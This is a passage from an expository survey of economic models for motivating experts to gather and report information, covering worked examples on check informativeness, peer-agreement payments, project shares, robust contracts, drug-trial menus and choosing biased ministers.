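| High | 0 | 0.41 | 0.59 |

The middle row is the average of the other two, so the principal could not tell whether every product in the market was middling or half were low and half were high, no matter how many similar products she ran this check on.

### Which check makes incentives cheaper

A firm may be able to choose what to base payment on. Xia compares two checks, sales and customer surveys, for the case of two states. Sales are good with probability 0.7 before a success and 0.3 before a failure, while surveys are good with probability 0.5 before a success and 0.2 before a failure. Neither check is more informative than the other in Blackwell's sense. From even odds, for instance, good surveys raise the probability of success to 0.714 and good sales raise it only to 0.7, so a firm that acts only above 0.71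 would prefer the surveys. But bad sales are stronger evidence of failure than bad surveys.

If the consultant can't be fined, the firm always does better to base his pay on sales than on surveys, whatever experiment it wants and whatever that experiment costs him. The balanced test costs the firm 0.75 on average if it bases his pay on sales and 0.883 if it uses surveys.

Two such checks can be compared using the ratio of each result's probability before a failure to its probability before a success. For sales, the ratio is 0.43 for a good result and 2.33 for a bad one, a gap of 1.90. For surveys, the ratios are 0.4 and 1.6, a gap of 1.20. Inverting the ratios gives a second gap, which is 1.90 for sales and about 1.88 for surveys. Xia proves that one check is always at least as cheap as another exactly when both of its gaps are at least as large. Each gap measures how much incentive the firm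 gets for each dollar of rent it leaves the agent.

Xia notes that with two states and two results, an employer who pays a salesman for production can rank two checks only if Blackwell's ordering ranks them. A consultant's incentive depends only on the difference between the payments for a right and a wrong report. This places a weaker requirement on the check, so more pairs of checks can be ranked.

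### Feedback on a continuous scale

Outcomes such as early sales usually take more than two values. *Incentivizing Truth Exploration and Honest Reporting* (Shao and Fang, 2025) models the principal as an investor who sees the value of her portfolio after she follows an expert's advice. The value depends on his report, the true state of the market and random noise. The expert either learns the state for certain, at a cost c, or learns nothing.

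Their contract pays a bonus if the feedback falls close to the average value it would have if the report were true. To see why the range that earns the bonus should be narrow, suppose there are two equally likely states, and the feedback averages 1 after a correct report and 0 after a wrong one. The noise follows a Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak at zero, and its average size is 0.5. The table gives the bonus and the average payment that just make the expert willing to work, in multiples of c.

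| The expert gets the bonus if feedback is | Bonus | Average payment |
|---|---|---|
| Within 0.5 of 1 | 4.2 | 2.67 |
| Within 0.1 of 1 | 13 | 2.35 |
| Within 0.01 of 1 | 117 | 2.317 |
| *Limit, with no cap on the bonus* | | *2.313* |
| *If the investor could see the state* | *2* | *2* |

Feedback very close to 1 is about seven times as likely after a correct report as after a wrong one, and a wider target includes values that distinguish the two less well. Shao and Fang prove that, for noise of this type, the extra cost compared with the best honest contract shrinks at least as fast as 1/B, where B is the largest payment allowed. A linear program finds the bonuses quickly, even with many states. The narrow target seems impractical for most experts, though, because in the third row an expert who works hard and reports the truth gets paid only about one time in fifty.

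When the principal can see the state in this model, her most profitable contract pays only for correct reports and keeps the expert honest. When her feedback is noisy, keeping him honest may cost more than it is worth to her. Shao and Fang give an example with four states in which reports of the first two are equally good for her when either is true. Keeping the expert honest costs her at least 5/3 on average, and she saves 2/25 with a contract under which he reports the second state when he has seen the first. Shao and Fang also prove that if a false report would always harm her enough, at least one of her best contracts keeps the expert honest.

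### Paying on the decision

The principal may also have private impressions that cannot be written into a contract. Whitmeyer and Zhang describe a baseball team that evaluates a scout's prospect further at its training facility. The team's opinion is subjective, but anyone can see whether it keeps the player, so the scout's bonus can depend on that decision. Similarly, headhunters often get a fraction of the salary of a candidate the firm hires.

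These bonuses work only because the team has its own information. If it signed everyone the scout recommended, its decision would add nothing to his report, and he would recommend everyone. When the team also evaluates the player itself, its decision is another noisy check on the state.

Whitmeyer and Zhang point out three drawbacks. The principal may not be able to induce every experiment, the agent may earn a larger rent, and the bonus may distort the principal's own decision. For example, a team that owes its scout $5,000 for a signing will turn down a player it expects to be worth only $3,000 more than he costs. Paying on early sales avoids this last problem, because the firm doesn't choose them.

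### When the aim is to persuade someone else

*Moral Hazard in Delegated Bayesian Persuasion* (Youmbi Fotso, Chen and Zhu, 2026) studies a principal who pays an intermediary to influence a third party's decision, as when a credit rating agency's findings sway investors. The intermediary may choose any experiment that satisfies Bayes plausibility. The third party sees the resulting belief, which the intermediary can't alter or hide, and then acts. The contract can depend only on that action.

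Suppose the prosecutor from *Bayesian Persuasion* hires an investigator. The prior probability of guilt is 0.3, and the judge convicts if that probability rises to at least 0.5. Reaching a belief x costs the investigator (x − 0.3)². The prosecutor pays him t for a conviction and nothing for an acquittal, so his net payoff is −(x − 0.3)² when x is below 0.5 and t − (x − 0.3)² when x is 0.5 or higher.

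Beliefs above 0.5 cost the investigator more than a belief of exactly 0.5 and pay the same, so he never produces them. The tangent line touches his payoff at the corner at 0.5 and at a lower belief l, which gives a payment of t = (0.5 − l)². A payment of 0.09 produces posteriors of 0.2 and 0.5, with convictions in a third of cases. A payment of 0.25 produces posteriors of 0 and 0.5, which is the prosecutor's ideal investigation, with convictions in 60 percent of cases.

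No payment will get the expert to produce posteriors of 0 and 0.6, though Bayes plausibility allows them. Youmbi Fotso and colleagues explain why geometrically. A payment on the action is the same at every belief that leads to that action, so its graph against the belief is a set of flat steps. The principal can choose the height of each step but not its slope. A payment on the state gives her a sloped line for each report, which is why she could place each posterior where she wanted.

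This prosecutor doesn't mind the restriction, because he wants convictions and gains nothing from making the judge more certain than she needs to be to convict. But the restriction defeats the purpose of investigating for someone who wants to know the truth. If the judge hired the investigator herself and paid him according to her verdict, she would get only posteriors of 0 and 0.5, however much she paid. As before, these are worthless to her.

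An intermediary with a stake in the outcome is more useful. Suppose an auditor gains 1/2 in reputation whenever the third party's action turns out to be right. The prior is 1/2, the third party approves at a belief of 1/2 or more, and the cost of reaching belief x is (x − 1/2)². With no payment, the auditor runs the balanced test, with posteriors of 1/4 and 3/4, because its stake gives it the same incentive as the contract that paid 1/2 for a correct prediction. A bonus of 0.1 for approval moves the posteriors to 0.15 and 0.65 and raises approvals from 50 to 70 percent. The posteriors stay 1/2 apart, so the bonus can make the auditor more lenient, and a bonus for rejection can make it stricter, but neither makes it investigate more thoroughly.

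Youmbi Fotso and colleagues show that if the principal can charge the intermediary as well as pay it, the cheapest contract for an experiment costs her, on average, the experiment's research cost plus the intermediary's outside option, minus whatever the intermediary gains from the resulting actions. She therefore chooses, among the experiments she can induce, the one that is best for her and the intermediary together, without weighing the third party's interests.

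### Paying experts to agree

A principal who cannot check a report herself can hire more than one expert and compare their reports. In Azrieli's model, each expert chooses how hard to work, and harder work makes the expert's finding more likely to match the state. Given the state, the findings are independent. Azrieli proves that if the principal can't fine the experts, the cheapest contract pays them only when they all give the same report.

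Suppose the firm asks two consultants to run the balanced test separately. Each consultant's report can be checked against the other's, which is right 75 percent of the time. By the same calculation as for early sales, the firm must pay each of them 1 when they agree. They agree with probability 0.75² + 0.25² = 0.625, so the firm pays 1.25 in total for tests that cost the consultants 1/8. In the running example, the second test doesn't improve the firm's decision, so the firm would hire the second consultant only to keep the first one working. If the two agree, the firm does what it would have done after one report, and if they disagree, it is back at even odds.

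The firm could save money by hiring the second consultant only one time in ten, without telling the first, and paying the first 10 instead of 1 if their reports match. The first consultant's average pay stays at 0.625, and the second's falls to 0.0625. Azrieli leaves such contracts out of his model because the payments grow without limit as checks become rarer, which makes the contracts impractical and very sensitive to the experts' attitudes to risk.

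Azrieli describes a similar scheme that the US National Science Foundation piloted in 2013. Researchers who had applied for grants ranked one another's proposals, and an applicant's own proposal moved up or down according to how well his ranking matched the overall one. On Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online market for small tasks, an employer can likewise give the same task to several workers and pay only those whose answers match.

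Azrieli finds that the best contract tends to use a few experts rather than spread the work over many, and often pays them unequally, even if they are equally able. Two experts who are right 7/8 and 5/8 of the time are more informative than two who are right 3/4 of the time, and those two are more informative than three who are right 2/3 of the time, although the total gain over guessing is the same in all three cases. Experts who work very little are also hard to check against each other, because they agree about half the time whether or not one of them slacks off. If even the first bit of effort has a positive marginal cost, the cost of hiring n experts grows without limit as n rises.

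The weakness is that the experts can agree without investigating. If both consultants always say "success", each gets 1 for certain and does no work, whereas each nets only 0.5625 if both do what the firm wants.

Azrieli replies that they first have to settle on the same answer. Two consultants who can't communicate and pick answers at random match half the time, so each expects 0.5, which is less than 0.5625. Investigating gives them something to coordinate on, because each expects the other's report to be close to the truth. He borrows the idea from Thomas Schelling, who argued that people who can't communicate coordinate on whatever stands out. The defence is much weaker when one answer stands out from the start. If nine products in ten fail, for example, both consultants can guess what a lazy colleague would write. The defence also fails if the consultants can communicate.

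Bad outcomes are easier to eliminate when experts do many tasks, and Azrieli credits Dasgupta and Ghosh (2013) with showing how. One way is to pay each expert 1 when the two agree about the same product and deduct 1 when the first expert's report on one product matches the second's report on a different one. If both always say "success", the payment and the deduction cancel and they earn nothing. If both run the balanced test on products with even odds, they agree about the same product 62.5 percent of the time and match across products 50 percent of the time, so each earns 0.125 on average, twice the cost of the test.

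This stops experts from giving the same answer every time, but not from copying the same source. Two consultants who both repeat a trade magazine's verdict on each product will always agree about the same product but match across different products only about half the time. Each earns 0.5 on average, four times what honest work would pay, even if the magazine's verdicts are worthless.

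## Rewarding the expert through the decision

Two consultants who copy a trade magazine have no reason to care whether it is right, because their pay doesn't depend on what the client earns. The client could instead give an expert a stake in her decision. The largest stake is the whole project. If she sells it to him for a fixed price, he has the same reasons to investigate as she had.

In the running example, a consultant who owns the project finds out the truth, earns 2 and spends 1/4 on research. If he has no other offers, he will pay up to 1.75 for the project, which is also the most the principal could make if she watched him work. But he needs to have 1.75, and he has to pay even if the project goes badly.

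### A buyer who can change his mind

Suppose a firm sells a project to a consultant. The project pays its owner 0.6 for launching a product that succeeds, 0.4 for dropping one that would have failed, and nothing otherwise. These are the payments from the earlier prediction contract, so the consultant runs the same experiment, with posteriors of 0.65 and 0.15. He expects to net 0.3225 before paying for the project, and the firm charges him exactly that. Without him, the firm would launch the product and expect to earn 0.3. The sale usually fails if the consultant can investigate before he is bound to pay.

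Now suppose he can hand the project back without paying:

| | Must pay | Can hand it back |
|---|---|---|
| Posteriors, with probabilities | 0.65 (0.7), 0.15 (0.3) | 0.69 (0.375), 0.39 (0.625) |
| Consultant's net | 0 | 0.013 |
| Firm's earnings | 0.3225 | 0.274 |

The expert runs a milder test and returns the project whenever the result is bad. The firm then drops the product and does worse than if it had never tried to sell.

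The fixed price amounts to a bet on success, which the firm can cancel by charging 0.4725 if the product succeeds and 0.1725 if it fails. The average price is still 0.3225, but the consultant no longer gains by walking away. The running example is one of the rare exceptions that Whitmeyer and Zhang allow. A fixed price needs no correction there because a correct decision is worth 2 in either state.

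### A share of the proceeds

A consultant who can't afford the project can still take a share of what it earns. In the running example, a quarter share pays him 1/2 when the decision is right and nothing when it is wrong. This is the cheapest contract without fines that gets him to run the balanced test, and the firm keeps 1.125.

| Consultant's share | How often his test is right | What the firm keeps |
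|---|---|---|
| 1/8 | 62.5% | 1.094 |
| 1/4 | 75% | 1.125 |
| 3/8 | 87.5% | 1.094 |
| 1/2 | 100% | 1 |

No contract without fines does better here than the quarter share. This is partly because a wrong decision happens to earn the firm nothing in either state, so a consultant paid a share of the earnings gets nothing when the decision is wrong.

With the unequal stakes of 0.6 and 0.4, paying the consultant a share works badly. A consultant with a share s would choose posteriors s/2 apart, centred on 0.4, the belief at which the two decisions are equally good. The prior of 1/2 lies between them only if s is above 0.4. With a smaller share, he does no research and tells the firm to launch. With a larger one, the firm keeps at most 0.6 × 0.375 = 0.225, so it should launch without him.

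A plain share can also waste money by paying the consultant for earnings that don't depend on the firm's decision. Suppose the firm earns another 4 from its existing products whenever the market is strong, whatever it decides about the new one. A quarter share of all earnings gives the consultant an extra 1 in a strong market but no extra reason to investigate. The firm should subtract that 4 from its earnings before calculating his share.

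Whitmeyer and Zhang describe a 2021 paper by Clark and Reggiani in which the agent both investigates and makes the decision. A contract is efficient if no other contract would make one side better off without hurting the other. Clark and Reggiani show that every efficient contract consists of a fraction of output, a transfer that depends on the state, and a distortion. The state-dependent transfer has the same effect as taking out the 4. The distortion further adjusts the agent's pay, for example because he can't cover large losses. With an entropy cost, the distortion depends only on the decision he takes, and it rewards or penalises each decision according to its risk of causing bankruptcy.

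A penalty of this kind affects the research as well as the decision. Suppose a consultant has a quarter share and the firm charges him 0.1 whenever he launches. His posteriors move from 1/4 and 3/4 to 0.35 and 0.85, and he launches 30 percent of the time instead of 50 percent. Average output falls from 1.5 to 1.42. A contract with such a loss can be efficient only if the penalty brings some other benefit, such as a lower risk of bankruptcy.

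### When she doesn't know how he can learn

To choose the best share, the firm has to know what research costs. In *Robust incentives for information acquisition*, Carroll (2019) looks for the contract without fines that maximizes a principal's worst-case profit when she knows only some of the ways the expert can learn.

Paying the expert a share guarantees the employer a minimum payoff because it ties her earnings to his. Carroll, in *Robust Incentives for Effort*, explains this with a worker who can produce 90 at a cost of 10. If he gets a third of the output, he can net 30 − 10 = 20. He will switch to an unforeseen method only if it nets him at least as much, so his pay is always at least 20. The employer keeps twice what she pays him, so she always gets at least 40.

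In the running example, the same reasoning implies that a firm that cares only about the worst case should hire nobody. Suppose the firm knows the usual costs but fears there may be cheaper experiments. With a quarter share, the consultant nets 5/16 from the balanced test. If he also has a free test that is right five times in eight, it nets him 5/16 too, and he may use it instead. The firm then keeps 3/4 × 1.25 = 0.9375, less than the 1 it could earn alone. More generally, a share s of up to a half guarantees the firm only 1 − s². If research cost a quarter as much, a quarter share would guarantee 1.3125 and hiring would be worthwhile. The worst-case approach therefore suits a firm that knows its consultant has at least one cheap and reliable method.

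Carroll's best contract is slightly more complicated than a share. Suppose a firm has three options, with these earnings:

| Decision | Customers want the new product | They don't |
|---|---|---|
| National launch | 10 | 0 |
| Regional launch | 7 | 4 |
| No launch | 3 | 5 |

The firm asks the expert which decision is best and follows his advice. It also asks which decision would be best if a national launch were impossible, and pays him a share of what that second choice would have earned. The second choice earns at least 4 when customers don't want the product, so in that state the firm can subtract 4 from the earnings before calculating his share, and he never has to pay the firm. If the national launch counted towards his pay, the firm couldn't subtract anything in that state, because a national launch would earn zero. With a one-third share, excluding the national launch saves the firm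 4/3 whenever the expert advises against it and customers turn out not to want the product. However, the contract then doesn't reward him for evidence that would only help the firm choose between a regional and a national launch. Carroll proves that some contract of this form, with a suitable list of decisions, gives the best possible guarantee.

### Promising a decision in advance

Some experts care about the decision itself, so a principal can motivate them without money. The prosecutor in *Bayesian Persuasion* gets 60 defendants in 100 convicted when only 30 are guilty. If the judge could commit in advance to convict only when the evidence proves guilt, the prosecutor would reveal the truth in every case, since 30 convictions are better for him than none. The judge would then never be wrong.

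Gao and Luo (2023), in *Robust Information Acquisition Design*, study promises of this kind. The principal announces what she will do after every experiment and every posterior, and the expert then chooses an experiment, which costs him nothing. She can always threaten to take the action he likes least if he doesn't reveal the state. His best way to defy her is to reveal nothing, so she has to check only one inequality:

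Σ over ω of p(ω) u(d(ω), ω) ≥ the minimum over actions a of Σ over ω of p(ω) u(a, ω).

Here p is the prior, u is the expert's payoff, and d(ω) is the decision she wants to take in state ω. The left side is his expected payoff if he reveals the truth, and the right side is his expected payoff if he stays silent and she punishes him.

For the prosecutor, an acquittal is the worst outcome in every state, so the inequality holds for any decision rule and any prior. Gao and Luo prove that the principal is free to choose any decision rule at every prior only if one action is the expert's least favourite in every state.

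The threat is weaker when the expert's preferences depend on the state. Suppose an employee suits one of two posts, with even odds, and wants that one. His employer wants him in the other, where she is short of staff. If he takes an aptitude test that reveals which post suits him, he will get the wrong one. If he refuses, she has to guess and he gets the right one half the time, so no promise will make him take the test. Gao and Luo show that, with two actions, a rule works at every prior exactly when the expert is at least as likely to get an action in any state where he prefers it as in any state where he doesn't.

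In theory these promises never lead to a bad decision, because the expert reveals everything and the principal never has to punish him. But real investigations rarely end in certainty, and a judge who had promised to convict only on proof would have to acquit a defendant she thought 95 percent likely to be guilty. Research also costs money, and if proving the truth cost the prosecutor more than 0.3 of the value of a conviction, he wouldn't investigate and the judge would acquit everybody.

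### A choice of permitted trials

A regulator may be unable to promise to reject a drug it believes to be good, but it can still decide which trials to accept. Wittbrodt and Yoder (2025), in *Delegating Experiments*, study a regulator that offers a menu of trials to a company with a private opinion of its own drug. The company pays for the trial and wants approval whether or not the drug works.

Suppose the regulator approves a drug if it is at least two-thirds likely to work. An optimistic company puts that probability at 1/2, and a pessimistic one puts it at 1/8. The table shows a menu that separates them. Research costs are based on the log-likelihood formula, and money is measured in units where approval is worth 1.

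| | Demanding trial | Modest trial |
|---|---|---|
| Good drugs that pass | 90% | 40% |
| Bad drugs that pass | 5% | 2% |
| Cost to the company | 0.197 | 0.060 |
| Net to the optimistic company | 0.278 | 0.150 |
| Net to the pessimistic company | −0.040 | 0.008 |

The optimistic company picks the demanding trial and the pessimistic one picks the modest trial, so the regulator learns each company's opinion from its choice. A pass in the demanding trial raises the regulator's belief to 0.95, and a pass in the modest one raises it to 0.74. The regulator approves the drug in both cases. If it accepted only the demanding trial, the pessimistic company would not run a trial.

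The menu separates the companies because a good drug gains more from the demanding trial than a bad one does. Medical statisticians measure this gap with Youden's index, the share of good drugs that pass minus the share of bad ones that pass. The index is 0.85 for the demanding trial and 0.38 for the modest one. A more optimistic company puts more weight on the gap, so in any workable menu it runs a trial whose index is at least as high as that of a less optimistic company's trial.

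Learning the company's opinion can also hurt the regulator. A trial that is right nine times in ten can raise a belief of 1/3 to 9/11, which is enough for approval, but it can raise a belief of 1/8 only to 9/16, which is not. A company would therefore have no reason to run this trial if the regulator knew it was pessimistic. Wittbrodt and Yoder prove that the regulator still does at least as well with a menu that reveals every company's opinion as with one that lets companies with different opinions choose the same trial.

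The regulator must reject some good drugs to get this information. If it raises the index of the pessimistic company's trial, that trial becomes more attractive to the optimistic company, and the regulator has to make the optimistic company's own trial more attractive too, so it keeps the index down. In the best menu, the most optimistic company runs an efficient trial, and good drugs fail too often in the trials that other companies run. The regulator may offer the least optimistic companies no trial they would want to run.

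### Hiring someone who disagrees

A principal who can neither pay nor make promises may still be able to choose whom she asks. Ilinov, Matveenko and colleagues (2022), in *Optimally Biased Expertise*, consider a president who appoints a minister to choose between two policies. Both want the right policy, but only the minister puts in the effort to identify it, so he does less research than she would like. She can pick from candidates whose prior opinions she knows.

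Suppose first that a minister can learn either the whole truth or nothing, and that learning it costs him 0.35 of the value of a correct policy. The president thinks the first policy is right with probability 0.7. A minister who agrees with her will choose that policy without investigating, because choosing it is worth 0.7 to him and investigating is worth only 1 − 0.35 = 0.65. A minister who thinks the odds are even will investigate, because a guess is worth only 0.5 to him. The president should appoint the undecided minister, since he will find out which policy is right.

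If ministers can choose any experiment, a minister investigates mainly to avoid mistakes in the state he thinks more likely, and an undecided minister takes less care to avoid mistakes in that state than the president wants. The table uses the paper's formulas for an entropy cost, scaled so that an undecided minister is right four times in five.

| Minister's prior for the first policy | Right if the first policy is best | Right if the second is best | Overall, by the president's estimate |
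|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 95% | 44% | 80% |
| 0.604 | 89% | 66% | 82% |
| 0.5 | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| 0.3 | 44% | 95% | 60% |

The best minister leans the same way as the president but less strongly. If her prior is μ, his should be

√μ / (√μ + √(1 − μ)),

whatever the research costs. Compared with a minister who shares her opinion, he makes more than twice as many mistakes when the first policy is best, but far fewer when the second is. A minister who leans strongly the other way is worse than none, because she would be right 70 percent of the time without any advice.

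Ilinov and colleagues show that in this setting the president can do as well by choosing the right minister as by paying one for a particular decision, and that paying for outcomes wouldn't do better. A bonus for choosing the second policy would make a minister who agrees with her investigate more evenly, but the less certain minister does so without a bonus. The gain is small, two percentage points in this example, and she has to know what the candidates really think. Ilinov and colleagues assume that ministers have public reputations for their views. A candidate without such a reputation who knew how she chose would have good reason to sound less sure than he was.
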